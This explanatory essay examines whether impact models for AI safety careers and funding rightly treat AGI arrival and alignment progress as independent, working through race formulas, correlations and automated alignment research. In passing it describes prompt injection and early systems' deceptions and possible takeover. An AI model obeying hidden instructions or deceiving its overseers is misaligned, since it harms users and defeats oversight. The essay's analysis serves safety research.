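# Are AGI progress and AI safety progress independent? What the assumption does to estimates of the value of safety work

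## What do impact models assume about AGI and safety progress?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety is the field that tries to make advanced AI do what people intend without causing a catastrophe. Its main technical part is alignment research, which deals with the goals and behaviour of the AI systems themselves. Some people who work in the field, fund it or are thinking of joining it have tried to calculate how much good one more researcher or grant would do. An impact model is a calculation of this kind. It uses beliefs about AI to estimate how much a person, a grant or a policy lowers the chance of catastrophe.

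Impact models consider both capability progress, which is progress in what AI systems can do, and safety progress, which is progress in making those systems safe. Capability progress matters here because it determines how near AGI is. Nobody knows when either kind of progress will reach its goal, so modellers use timelines, which are probability distributions over dates. For example, a timeline might give a 5% chance of AGI by the end of next year, a 40% chance within ten years and perhaps some chance that AGI never comes. Most users of these models care about the marginal value of safety work, which is how much one more unit of work raises the chance of a good outcome. The marginal value of a field's next recruit can be tiny even if the field as a whole is enormously valuable.

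Many impact models treat the date AGI arrives and the date researchers solve the safety problem as statistically independent. Under this assumption, learning for certain that AGI will arrive in 2031 would not change your forecast for safety research. Modellers seldom defend the assumption as a belief about the world. They adopt it mostly because it makes the arithmetic possible, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to write out in full.

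### A race between two dates

That model sits behind an online calculator that went up in May 2022 for people weighing a career in AI safety. It has two random dates. AGI arrives at date X, and researchers solve alignment at date Z. If Z comes first, the world is safe. If X comes first, the AGI kills everyone with probability p, which is the chance that AGI is deadly by default, when nobody has solved alignment beforehand. So

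P(doom) = p × P(Z > X)

To get a number out of this, a user supplies a curve for each date. Let g(t) be the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and let F(t) be the chance that researchers have solved alignment by time t. Then

P(doom) = p × ∫ g(t) × [1 − F(t)] dt

The formula weights each possible AGI arrival date by its likelihood, multiplies that by the chance that alignment is still unsolved on that date, and adds up the results. The area under g is the chance that anyone ever builds AGI, and F levels off at the chance that the alignment problem has a solution people can find. Both can be below 100%. The calculator counts the risk from worlds with no findable solution separately, because extra effort can't reduce it.

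Independence comes in at the square bracket. The formula that holds whether or not the dates are independent is

P(doom) = p × ∫ g(t) × P(Z > t | X = t) dt

where the last factor is the chance that alignment is still unsolved at t *given that* AGI arrives at t. A world in which AGI arrives in 2030 might have a quite different history of safety research from a world in which it arrives in 2070, and this factor has room for that. Assuming independence lets the modeller replace it with 1 − F(t), so that one alignment curve serves for all worlds.

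Under the independence assumption, the date of AGI still affects risk. Early AGI leaves researchers less time, so F(t) is lower and the model gives a higher chance of doom. But the assumption rules out the pace of safety research changing with the pace of AI progress. Fifteen years of safety work therefore achieve the same amount whether AGI arrives at the end of them or half a century later.

The calculator makes a second, less obvious independence assumption, that p is the same whenever AGI arrives. Under this assumption, AGI from a hurried race this decade is exactly as deadly by default as AGI from a slow, cautious effort in the 2080s.

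The formula makes sense only if "AGI" means a system that could kill everyone and X is the date that system arrives. A user who enters a published forecast for a milder milestone, such as AI that matches professionals at most office work, will estimate something slightly different.

### How one person changes the odds

The model assumes that a worker makes time pass faster for alignment research. During a career from t₁ to t₂, the field moves 1 + s times as fast as it otherwise would. Formally, the new curve is F(u(t)), where u is a clock that runs at speed 1 + s during the career and at normal speed before and after it.

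If a hypothetical thirty-year career has s = 0.1%, it puts the field 0.03 years, or about eleven days, ahead of where it would have been. The lead is permanent. For example, alignment research reaches on 1 January the state it would otherwise have reached on 12 January.

Eleven days make a difference only if AGI happens to arrive inside them, after the new solution date and before the old one. The calculator's author compares this to voting: a voter decides an election only if the other votes are exactly tied, and the value of voting is the small chance of a tie multiplied by the large stakes. For a small lead the fall in P(doom) is approximately

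p × ∫ g(t) × f(t) × δ(t) dt

where f is the density of the alignment date and δ(t) is the lead that the field has gained by time t. The product g × f is large where both timelines put a lot of probability on the same dates. It is also a second place where independence does the work. What marginal value really depends on is the chance that the two dates nearly coincide, and multiplying two separate forecasts gives that chance only if they are independent.

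One way to estimate s in the calculator is to multiply the share of all alignment progress that comes from the worker's organisation by the amount by which the worker speeds that organisation up. For example, if an organisation is responsible for 2% of progress and a worker makes it 5% faster, s is 0.1% (these figures are also invented). The estimate of the speed-up has to allow for replacement, because an organisation that fails to hire one person usually hires someone slightly worse. The multiplication holds only for small speed-ups, because an organisation that became several times faster would soon be waiting for results from the others.

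For users who think a safety job can bring AGI nearer, the calculator lets the worker speed up the AGI clock as well as the safety clock. But it has no way to represent AGI progress changing the pace of safety progress, or the reverse.

With his own inputs, which he calls a crude guess, the author estimated a 13% chance of doom and about a 3 in 100,000 chance that a researcher would avert it by spending a whole career at a medium-sized safety organisation.

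### What the model leaves out

The model's first stated simplification, and the most relevant here, is that "progress towards AGI doesn't speed up AI safety". The only link between the two processes in the model is that nobody builds an unsafe AGI once researchers have solved alignment.

The next simplification is that alignment is either solved or not. In this model, "solved" requires both a technical solution and an alignment tax (the extra cost of building the safe system instead of the unsafe one) so low that everybody accepts it. The date Z therefore depends partly on economics and politics. A researcher who speeds up the technical work by 0.1% may speed up Z by rather less if the slow part is getting every developer to adopt the result.

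He also ignores everything after 2100 and treats the size of the worker's speed-up, s, as known. When the speed-up is small, its effect on P(doom) is nearly proportional to s, so using the average speed-up gives about the same answer as averaging over the uncertainty. For someone who might transform the field or might achieve nothing, using the average gives a badly wrong answer.

The author calls the listed assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and says he does not know in which direction better ones would move the result. When he announced the tool, he called the independence assumption a vastly inaccurate approximation and said he could not think of a simple way to account for advanced AI speeding up safety work. Because the direction of the error is unknown, a user cannot treat the calculator's answer as a lower or upper bound.

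### A worked example

If the yearly chances are constant, the whole model can be written on one line. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the example leaves out the 2100 cut-off.

Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year in which it has not yet arrived, that researchers have a 3% chance of solving alignment in each year in which they have not yet solved it, and that p = 0.5. Treat these as continuous rates, so that ties never happen. Under independence the chance that neither event has happened by year t is e^(−0.05t) × e^(−0.03t), and the chance that AGI comes first is

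∫ 0.05 × e^(−0.08t) dt = 0.05 / 0.08 = 62.5%

Half of those cases end badly, so P(doom) is about 31%. Dropping the cut-off barely changes the result, because the chance that both dates fall after 2100 is about 0.3%.

Suppose one person permanently speeds up alignment research by 0.1%, which is each person's share in a field of a thousand equally productive people. The yearly rate for alignment rises from 3% to 3.003%, the chance that AGI comes first becomes 0.05 / 0.08003, and P(doom) falls from 31.250% to about 31.238%. That reduction of 0.012 percentage points gives the person roughly a 1 in 8,500 chance of preventing extinction.

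A shorter formula gives the same answer. If r is the chance that AGI comes first, a small permanent speed-up s lowers P(doom) by about p × r × (1 − r) × s. The table keeps p = 0.5 and s = 0.1% and varies the two rates.

| AGI, chance per year | Alignment, chance per year | AGI comes first | P(doom) | Fall in P(doom), percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 0.0117 |
| 10% | 3% | 76.9% | 38.5% | 0.0089 |
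| 5% | 0.5% | 90.9% | 45.5% | 0.0041 |
| 5% | 5% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0125 |
| 5% | 15% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.0094 |

An extra worker adds the most value when the race is even. They add less when alignment is far behind, because 0.1% of a very slow pace is very little, and less when alignment is far ahead, because it would probably win without them. Greater risk can therefore make an extra worker less useful, as happens between the first row and the second.

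Assuming a permanent speed-up overstates a worker's impact, because the worker will eventually retire. If the speed-up lasts T years and the field then returns to its old pace but keeps its lead, the benefit is that of a permanent speed-up multiplied by 1 − e^(−0.08T). Ten years of work give 55% of the full effect, and thirty years give 91%. The multiplier is the chance that at least one of the two dates falls within those T years. Work planned for year twenty-five is worth little in this example because one of the dates will probably have passed by then.

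The model can just as easily include the possibility that alignment has no findable solution. If that possibility has a 20% chance and AGI arrives sooner or later, AGI always comes first in that fifth of worlds. Those worlds contribute 10 percentage points of doom that no one can reduce. The total rises to 35%, and the worker's effect shrinks by a fifth, to about 0.009 percentage points.

In the example, the alignment rate is 3% a year both when AGI is forty years away and in the final months before it arrives, when laboratories have systems that can do nearly everything a researcher can do. The rate is constant because the example assumes both independence and a flat rate. An alignment curve could instead rise over calendar time, but under independence it would have to rise on the same schedule no matter when AGI arrived.

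### Career calculators without a race

Other calculators for the same career decision mostly have no second date at all, and the assumption is correspondingly harder to find.

A 2022 table of expected values estimates the value of a career in AI safety under views ranging from very sceptical to fairly alarmed. It defines strong AGI as a system that does most of today's economically useful tasks better than a very effective person in the relevant field. It deliberately uses mainly slow timelines, to test how far its author's views would have to shift before the career stopped looking worthwhile. The table represents safety progress as a single probability. In the columns where safety work plausibly matters, the research community has a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned. The table originally divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field.

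A commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher rather than the marginal value, because a field of 500 people should have well over half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. He suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative effort, with each doubling removing perhaps 5–10% of the remaining risk. The author added a correction to the spreadsheet, based on the user's estimate of the effect of halving the community.

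That repair addresses diminishing returns to adding people, but not whether better AI would change what those people can do. In his case for the career, the author does say that the range of useful research areas widens as AI capabilities grow, which acknowledges some dependence. But the user enters the chance of success directly and decides whether that figure allows for AI-assisted research. Users who don't consider the question will therefore assume independence by default, although the model neither states it nor strictly requires it.

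A calculator from early 2026, made by a university freshman choosing between careers, adopts the rule about doublings and assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort reduces risk by 5% in relative terms. On the safety side, the AGI date mainly determines when the career ends. A student who graduates in May 2029 and expects AGI around 2033 has about 3.6 working years. After a discount for inexperience, those years amount to 1.7 researcher-years, compared with roughly 15,000 for the whole field. An earlier AGI date means fewer years of work, but each year still produces the same kind of progress at the same rate. The author counts only human effort and doesn't say whether AI systems will add to it before AGI arrives.

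The career was estimated to be worth about $5 million a year in donations to effective global health charities. That figure deserves little weight, since in May 2026 the author conceded that he had attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose real estimate was 25%, and that the AGI forecast he had cited from the group did not exist. Correcting these inputs would not change how the model treats the AGI date, which is part of its structure.

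An older interactive tool for the same question goes further and leaves out dates entirely. The user enters the total risk from highly capable AI, the size of the safety community by the time such AI exists, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert. Its makers acknowledged that it ignores both the way early research can steer a field and the fact that some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. Because the tool has no timeline for AGI, the question of whether safety progress is independent of AGI progress doesn't arise. Like the others, though, it doesn't address whether AI will do some of the research.

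### A model about money

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* models how fast a group of donors should spend their money if AGI may come soon. The donors start with a fixed sum. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly and they can spend what is left on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies. The donors want to maximise the expected logarithm of their remaining capital, counting extinction as zero benefit.

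There is no alignment date in this set-up. Instead there is an unknown amount of research that safety requires, and the donors approach it by spending. Underneath, though, the structure is the one already described:

P(doom) = the sum, over all decades, of P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(research needed exceeds research bought by then)

The second factor has the same role as 1 − F(t) in the career model, but here the curve moves with money rather than time. Both unknowns, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed, follow log-normal distributions. These have long right tails, so a median of thirty years until AGI still leaves a real chance that it takes three hundred.

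The best spending schedule balances the interest earned by waiting, which pays for more research later, against the risk of spending too late. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* takes a median AGI date of around 2050 from a review of surveys. With that median, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI has still not appeared. Shorter timelines therefore call for faster spending, but the effect is smaller than one might expect. An earlier version of the model, in which the donors cared only about avoiding extinction, led to the same conclusion with much higher spending.

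In a discussion of the result, the model's author tried replacing money with labour, where people can either do research or recruit and train others. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would eventually need, that training returned 20%, and that the median AGI date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to use all labour to build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He was not sure he had modelled labour correctly, but the exercise shows how much the advice depends on the rate of return, for both money and labour.

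The model assumes independence without stating it. Its six inputs are starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a standard deviation for each of two unknowns, the AGI date and the research needed, with no correlation between them. The long list of assumptions includes, in the author's words, "all the implicit ones I could think of in five minutes". It covers perfect coordination among donors and the instant conversion of money into research at any scale, but not the link between the two unknowns.

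In this model, a given sum buys the same amount of research in every decade, regardless of how capable AI is at the time, so the only reason to wait is to earn interest. Donors who expected later grants to fund AI-assisted research would have another reason to wait, but the model has no input for it.

### Why modellers assume it

Impact models assume independence mostly because it is convenient. It lets a user take an AGI timeline from one source and an alignment timeline from another, or from their own intuition, and multiply the probabilities. Forecasters already produce AGI timelines, so the user only has to find or guess the alignment timeline. Without independence, the user needs a full joint distribution, which gives a probability to every pair of dates. For the 75 years from 2026 to 2100, that takes 75 × 75, or 5,625 numbers, compared with 150 for two separate forecasts, and few people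 have opinions that detailed. A modeller can reduce the number by assuming some mechanism that links the dates, but then has to defend the mechanism.

There is also no data to fill in the table. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can compare many cases to see whether early AGI tends to go with early or late solutions to alignment. Evidence has to come indirectly, from what AI systems already do for safety research and from arguments about how the two fields contribute to each other.

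Computation also limits what these models can include. The donor model allows one spending decision per decade because yearly decisions would have given the optimiser too many variables, and it followed failed attempts to solve more realistic models. A modeller who already has to simplify this much is unlikely to add a correlation between AGI progress and safety progress that nobody knows how to estimate.

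These are decent reasons to start by assuming independence, but much weaker reasons to trust the resulting estimates. A model that leaves out the correlation sets it to zero, and that value needs as much evidence as any other. Cook and Corlouer, who built a more detailed model of how fast donors should spend on AI risk, list the independence assumption among its limitations.

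## In what ways could the two depend on each other, and does correlation alone matter?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) mention two influences they left out. AI assistants may speed up safety research, and heavy spending on AI safety may draw attention to AI and so speed up investment in capabilities. They expect neither omission to matter much. These are two of at least four ways in which AGI progress and safety progress can depend on each other.

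The simplest form of dependence is a common cause. Computing power, funding and the general pace of research help both fields, so a chip shortage or a recession could delay AGI and safety together without either affecting the other. A common cause can also move the two dates in opposite directions. For example, a more competent world might solve alignment sooner and choose to build AGI later.

Capability progress may also speed up safety research directly, because better AI systems can do more of the work. Safety work can in turn move the AGI date, by producing techniques that capability researchers use or by removing an obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may hold capabilities back, since a laboratory can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research.

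Finally, how hard AGI is to make safe may depend on when or how it arrives. AGI built in a panic could be harder to make safe than the same AGI built slowly.

Correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, doesn't show why they do. Suppose the dates of AGI and of solving AI safety have a correlation of 0.6, and a law delays AGI by five years. If the dates are correlated only because both depend on funding, safety research continues as before and gains five years. If they are correlated because better AI speeds up safety research, the delay also slows some of that research, so the gain is smaller.

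### The difficulty may depend on the date

The two-date career calculator described in *The impact you might have working on AI safety* treats p, the chance that AGI is deadly if nobody has solved alignment, as constant. Several forecasts seem to contradict this. In *Forecasting thread*, which asked how AI risk varies with timelines, elifland (2022) put the chance of existential catastrophe at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% between 2025 and 2030, 55% in the 2030s, 50% between 2040 and 2060, and 45% later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a 50% risk if someone had built superintelligence that year, and guesses that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point.

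Other estimates fall faster. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous author's model of their life expectancy, includes a version in which the risk falls from 15% for AGI in 2023 to 1% by 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) shows a risk of 50% for AGI in the late 2020s, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for the following two decades and 15% for the rest of the century. Metaculus doesn't clearly label these figures as its community's forecast, so they deserve little weight.

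None of this shows that p varies. Even with a constant p, the calculator gives a lower risk for later AGI because researchers have had longer to solve alignment. With the invented rates from the earlier worked example (a 3% yearly chance of solving alignment and p = 0.5), the risk is 50% if AGI arrives today, 27% if it arrives in twenty years and 15% if it arrives in forty, a steeper fall than elifland's. Testing whether p is constant would require asking forecasters how deadly AGI would be at each date *if alignment were still unsolved*, and these forecasts don't include that condition.

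The case for a varying p therefore has to rest on arguments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons why a race makes AGI more dangerous. Developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers have less time to study systems at that level before more capable ones appear. Competition also moves people and AI labour from safety research to capabilities.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not from data. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits the share of computing power they use for capability research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 75% is an input,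 taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. How far the risk falls depends heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

AGI could also be more dangerous if it arrives later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* says that war and a hardware overhang could raise the risk. An overhang builds up when computing power keeps growing while something else holds AGI back. Capabilities can then jump once that obstacle is gone. elifland wasn't sure that longer timelines would help coordination, because the developers in the lead by then might care less about alignment.

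A variation on the worked example, with invented inputs, shows how much this matters. AGI again has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Suppose p is 80% for AGI that arrives in the next ten years and 30% for AGI that arrives later. Averaged over all arrival dates, p is still about 50%, but P(doom) rises from 31% to 36% because early AGI, which is more likely to arrive before a solution, is now also deadlier. If p is instead 20% in the first ten years and 70% afterwards, the average is again about 50%, but P(doom) falls to 27%.

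### A deadline that moves

The deadline for safety work may depend on what earlier AI systems do. One model of AI strategy has three "pillars": technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. Humanity needs 100 points across the three, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The model originally assumed that deploying any unaligned AGI means doom, which fixes the deadline at the first deployment.

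A critic replied that people might control the first generation or two of systems, for instance by restricting what they may do or catching most of their deceptions. The deadline would then be the first deployment of a system that could take over. Weaker AI might delay that deadline by making a takeover harder, for example by using up opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise exploit. It might also bring people closer to 100 points by helping with alignment research or giving convincing demonstrations of the danger. But it might instead cause enough damage to weaken the response. Even an optimist expects only a limited delay.

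In the two-date model, the same early systems could therefore move both X, here the date of the first system capable of takeover, and Z, the solution date.

### Published models that link the two

Many models describe a race between safety and capabilities, but most still set the timing of safety progress separately. *Safety timelines*, a post from the research group Apart Research, is probably the simplest published calculation that compares the two dates. It models the date alignment is solved as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, separately draws AGI dates from a Metaculus forecast for weak AGI, and finds a 58.7% chance that the solution comes first. The 2037 estimate comes from the few people willing to guess at a London gathering of fourteen. When a commenter objected that the dates were very unlikely to be independent, the reply was that the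 calculation only illustrated a method.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to AGI. In the model, the chance that AGI is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research, with diminishing returns. A later AGI date helps by allowing more time for that research. The learning rate is fixed, so AI's capabilities don't affect how much a year of research adds.

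One feature of Cook and Corlouer's model ties research to the AGI date. Their "fire alarm" is a final period just before AGI in which funders know that AGI is coming and can spend part of their remaining money. Because this period moves with the AGI date, a user can represent help from highly capable AI by setting high returns to research within it. Cook and Corlouer themselves expect extra money to buy very little research in those months, since few people would have access to the systems that matter, so they set the returns low.

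Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same basic model as the paper on racing laboratories and comes close to treating capability and safety progress jointly. Capability research, safety research and paying customers share one stock of computing power, so giving more to safety leaves less for the other two. The safety yield, a term in the equation for safety knowledge, can also rise as AI becomes more capable, but Gan holds it constant in the main scenario. Those settings imply that, at full speed, capability research is about 28 times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start, partly because of extra computing power but mostly because better models help with it. Safety research adds the same amount of knowledge in the last month as in the first.

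*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a strategic link between the two. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate that the firms' development doesn't affect. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm passes the threshold, and the risk never falls as the firm moves further past it. When that risk is high enough, the firms can settle into pacing, where they develop up to the threshold and then only as fast as it moves. Faster safety research would then bring advanced AI sooner, because the firms are waiting for it. When the risk is low, they race regardless of the threshold.

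Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by the gap between capability and safety. In the two-date model, the corresponding gap is Z − X, the number of years from AGI to the solution. As long as p is constant, P(doom) depends only on the chance that this gap is positive. AGI in 2030 with a solution in 2032 is as bad as AGI in 2070 with a solution in 2072. So a link between the fields changes the risk only if it changes the distribution of the gap.

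### Speeding up both by the same factor

Suppose AGI needs A years of work at today's pace and alignment needs B years. A common cause then speeds up or slows down both fields by the same factor, which may change over time. Let c(t) be the amount of work, in years at today's pace, that each field has done by date t. Then

c(X) = A and c(Z) = B

and because c only ever rises,

Z < X exactly when B < A.

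Because the speed has dropped out of the comparison, a funding boom, a long recession or a tenfold improvement in research tools changes both dates but not the chance that safety comes first. This holds even if nobody knows the speed in advance, provided the speed is independent of how much work each problem needs. Delaying both dates by the same number of years also leaves that chance unchanged, because the delay cancels when one date is subtracted from the other.

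The same is true in the worked example, where the yearly chances are constant and AGI comes first 62.5% of the time. If both AGI and safety progress go k times as fast, the chance that AGI comes first is 0.05k / (0.05k + 0.03k), which is still 62.5%.

Someone who ignores the common cause can still get a different estimate of the chance that AGI comes first. Suppose both fields will run at normal speed or both at ten times normal speed, with equal chances. The true chance that AGI comes first is 62.5% at either speed. A modeller who forecasts each date correctly but draws the two separately will sometimes pair a fast AGI project with a slow safety field, or the reverse, which can't happen here. Averaging over the four combinations gives 58.4%, which is closer to even because the impossible pairings add noise.

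If one worker permanently speeds up safety progress by 0.1%, the value of that speed-up is the same whatever pace AGI and safety progress share. But when both move faster, more of the progress happens during a career of fixed length. At double the pace, ten years of work give 80% of the permanent effect instead of 55%. If the pace doubled because the field hired twice as many people, however, each worker's share of the progress halves, and the figure falls to 40%.

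The assumption that a boom speeds up AGI and alignment by the same factor is a strong one. If a boom doubles the yearly chance of AGI but raises that of alignment by only half, AGI comes first 69% of the time. If the effects are swapped, the figure is 56%. Both booms bring both dates forward, so the correlation between the dates has the same sign in each case, but the first boom raises the risk that AGI comes first and the second lowers it. Some safety work, such as passing laws, also doesn't go twice as fast when computing power doubles.

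### Fixed forecasts, changing correlation

Most users of impact models start with a forecast for each date and have no common clock. What happens if they keep both forecasts and add only a correlation between them?

Normal distributions make this easy. Let μ be the expected value of each date, σ its standard deviation and ρ the correlation. The gap Z − X is then also normal, with mean m and standard deviation v, where

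m = μ_Z − μ_X

v² = σ_X² + σ_Z² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Z

The last term is twice the covariance. The chance that safety is late is Φ(m/v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Bringing safety forward slightly lowers that chance, per year gained, by the density of the gap at zero:

e^(−m²/2v²) / (v√(2π))

This is the chance of a near tie, which the career model found by multiplying two separate forecasts.

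The table uses invented inputs. Both dates have a standard deviation of ten years. In the lopsided race, AGI is expected in ten years and safety in twenty, while in the close race both are expected at the same time. Each value is the percentage-point fall in the chance that safety is late. Multiplying it by p gives the fall in P(doom).

| Correlation | Lopsided race: safety late | Lopsided race: value of one year | Close race: safety late | Close race: value of one year |
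|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 2.2 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 2.4 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 1.8 | 50% | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.7 | 50% | 8.9 |

The values are rates for a small change, so they can be inaccurate for larger ones. In the lopsided race with a correlation of 0.9, gaining a full year is worth 0.9 points, while the rate implies 0.7. The normal curves are also crude, since they give a 16% chance that AGI has already arrived.

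A higher correlation narrows the range of likely gaps without moving its centre. In the close race the centre is zero, so there are more near ties and an extra year of progress decides the outcome more often. In the lopsided race the centre is ten years. At first, some of the very large gaps shrink to nearly zero, and the value of an extra year rises slightly. As the correlation increases further, nearly every gap is close to ten years, so an extra year rarely changes the outcome. Strong correlation also removes most of the worlds in which safety wins because it was lucky and AGI was slow.

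More correlation raises the value of safety work as long as v, the uncertainty in the gap, is greater than the gap's size, |m|. Once v falls below |m|, more correlation lowers the value. In the lopsided race, the switch happens at a correlation of exactly 0.5.

If the forecasts have different spreads, there may be no turning point. With the same expected dates of ten and twenty years, the safety date could have a standard deviation of twenty years, which may be more realistic for a problem nobody knows how to solve. Even perfect correlation would then leave a standard deviation of ten years in the gap. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 would increase the value of a year from 1.6 to 2.4 points, whereas in the table the value falls from 2.2 to 0.7.

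Negative correlation widens the gap's range. It could arise if the race dynamics described in *Against racing to AGI* make safety progress slow in the worlds where AGI progress is fast. With a correlation of −0.5 in the lopsided race, safety is late 72% of the time, slightly less than under independence. The figure is lower because both forecasts are held fixed, so if safety is slower than average when AGI is fast, it has to be faster than average when AGI is slow. The lower figure is therefore not good news about racing.

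### Which way does dependence push?

The two-date model leaves out any help that advanced AI gives safety researchers, which makes it too pessimistic if the alignment forecast also left that help out. Help that only brings the solution forward can't make safety late when it would have been on time, so the risk falls or stays the same. In the lopsided race, help that moved the expected solution from twenty years away to ten would make the race even.

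But the person who forecast "twenty years" for safety may already have been counting on AI assistance. If so, accounting for the fact that this help arrives together with AGI changes only the correlation between the two dates. A correlation of 0.8 raises the chance that safety comes after AGI from 76% to 94%. If safety had instead been expected in ten years and AGI in twenty, the same correlation would have lowered that chance from 24% to 6%.

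Assuming independence can also make the value of one more safety researcher look either too high or too low. Two people could agree on a correlation of 0.8 and on the uncertainty in each date, and disagree only about whether safety is ten years behind. Assuming independence would overstate the value of a year of safety progress by about a fifth for the person who thinks it is behind, and understate it by more than half for the other.

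## Does more capable AI speed up safety research?

More capable AI can help safety researchers by giving them a real system to study and by doing some of the research itself.

### A system to study

Most practical safety research begins with a model that misbehaves. Researchers build a test that measures how often the behaviour happens, change the training and run the test again. They can't do this before the model exists. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page, and an AI system that reads it obeys the instruction. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the model behind the original ChatGPT as just a chatbot, whereas the newest models can use computers on their own. Prompt injection matters much more for a system that can open files and send emails.

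Some remedies also need a capable model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that reinforcement learning (training by reward) methods mostly failed on small models. They think the models were too weak and that the same methods might work on stronger ones. Someone with access only to small models might have concluded that these methods don't work.

A stronger version of this argument says that alignment can't get ahead of capabilities at all, because it needs a system to align. People who hold this view compare AI to fusion power, where safety engineers can't do much until they know how the reactor will work. Anyone who tries to align AGI in advance soon has to ask how it will learn and form concepts. Those are unanswered capability questions, and without experiments a researcher can't find out that a plausible answer is wrong.

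The opposing view is that the most important work is theoretical and has to be done in sequence, so it should start long before AGI. If all very capable minds end up thinking in similar ways, researchers could study how they think without knowing how the first one will be built. Sceptics reply that people who can't predict what AI will look like in five years have little reason to trust their predictions for ten. Nobody has shown whether capable minds do end up thinking alike, so early theory may not apply to the AGI that is eventually built.

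Some alignment research can be done before AGI, because current models already show many of the failures that worry researchers. But nobody can yet study a system more capable than the people studying it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to write down what they intend. Methods that work on these models may stop working on models above human level.

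The need for a real system puts a start date on part of the work. Suppose a question needs a system that appears k years before AGI, and answering it takes d years. If X is again the date of AGI and Z the date of the solution, then

Z ≥ X − k + d

and the solution can be ready in time only if d is less than k. To use invented numbers, if the system appears three years before AGI and the work takes five years, the solution is at least two years late whether AGI arrives in 2035 or in 2065. A model that assumes independence would give the 2065 world thirty extra years in which to find it.

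### AI as research labour

In a typical experimental project, a researcher reads earlier papers, picks an idea, writes code, trains a model, looks at the results and checks that any improvement holds up on new tests. An AI agent (a language model that can use a computer and carry out long tasks by itself) can take over one or all of these steps.

How much AI can speed up safety research depends on the kind of research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, for example through its training data. Empirical research is the most obvious fit for current AI.

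Wen and colleagues think alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer ones that need human judgement. AI could therefore help with the vague problems, even if it can't work on them, by doing the well-specified work and freeing researchers' time.

A laboratory can also copy an agent as often as it likes. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle do months of human research in hours. In practice, a hundred copies testing a hundred ideas at once need a hundred times the computing power, and an experiment that depends on the previous result still has to wait for it.

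### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, made building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" its main goal. The team argued that existing alignment techniques rely on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

Such a plan is appealing because each step can be small. People check that one AI system is trustworthy, use it to help align a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to help align the next. Nobody has to align a vastly superhuman system directly, but each system has to be capable and trustworthy enough to help align the next.

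The team collapsed before it reached its goal. Transformer reports that Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. He still thinks the plan can work, because he believes it is much easier to build a model that matches people at alignment research than to align one far smarter than people. Anthropic's fellowship programme has since produced three experiments in automated safety research, all published in 2026, and Leike co-authored one of them.

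### Training away a known failure

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that automates only a small part of a safety researcher's job. The agent starts from a single example of a model misbehaving and tries to train the misbehaviour away.

The agent first guesses which feature of the example triggers the failure. It writes 20 harmful queries that fit the guess and 20 similar-looking harmless ones, so that training won't teach the model to refuse everything. The failure rates then guide its next guesses. After ten rounds of five or six guesses each, the agent sets aside some of the most unusual queries for testing and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small, specialised set of data. The agent makes 30 fine-tuning attempts with different settings and mixtures of data. Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to fail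 on fewer than 5% of harmful queries while losing no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

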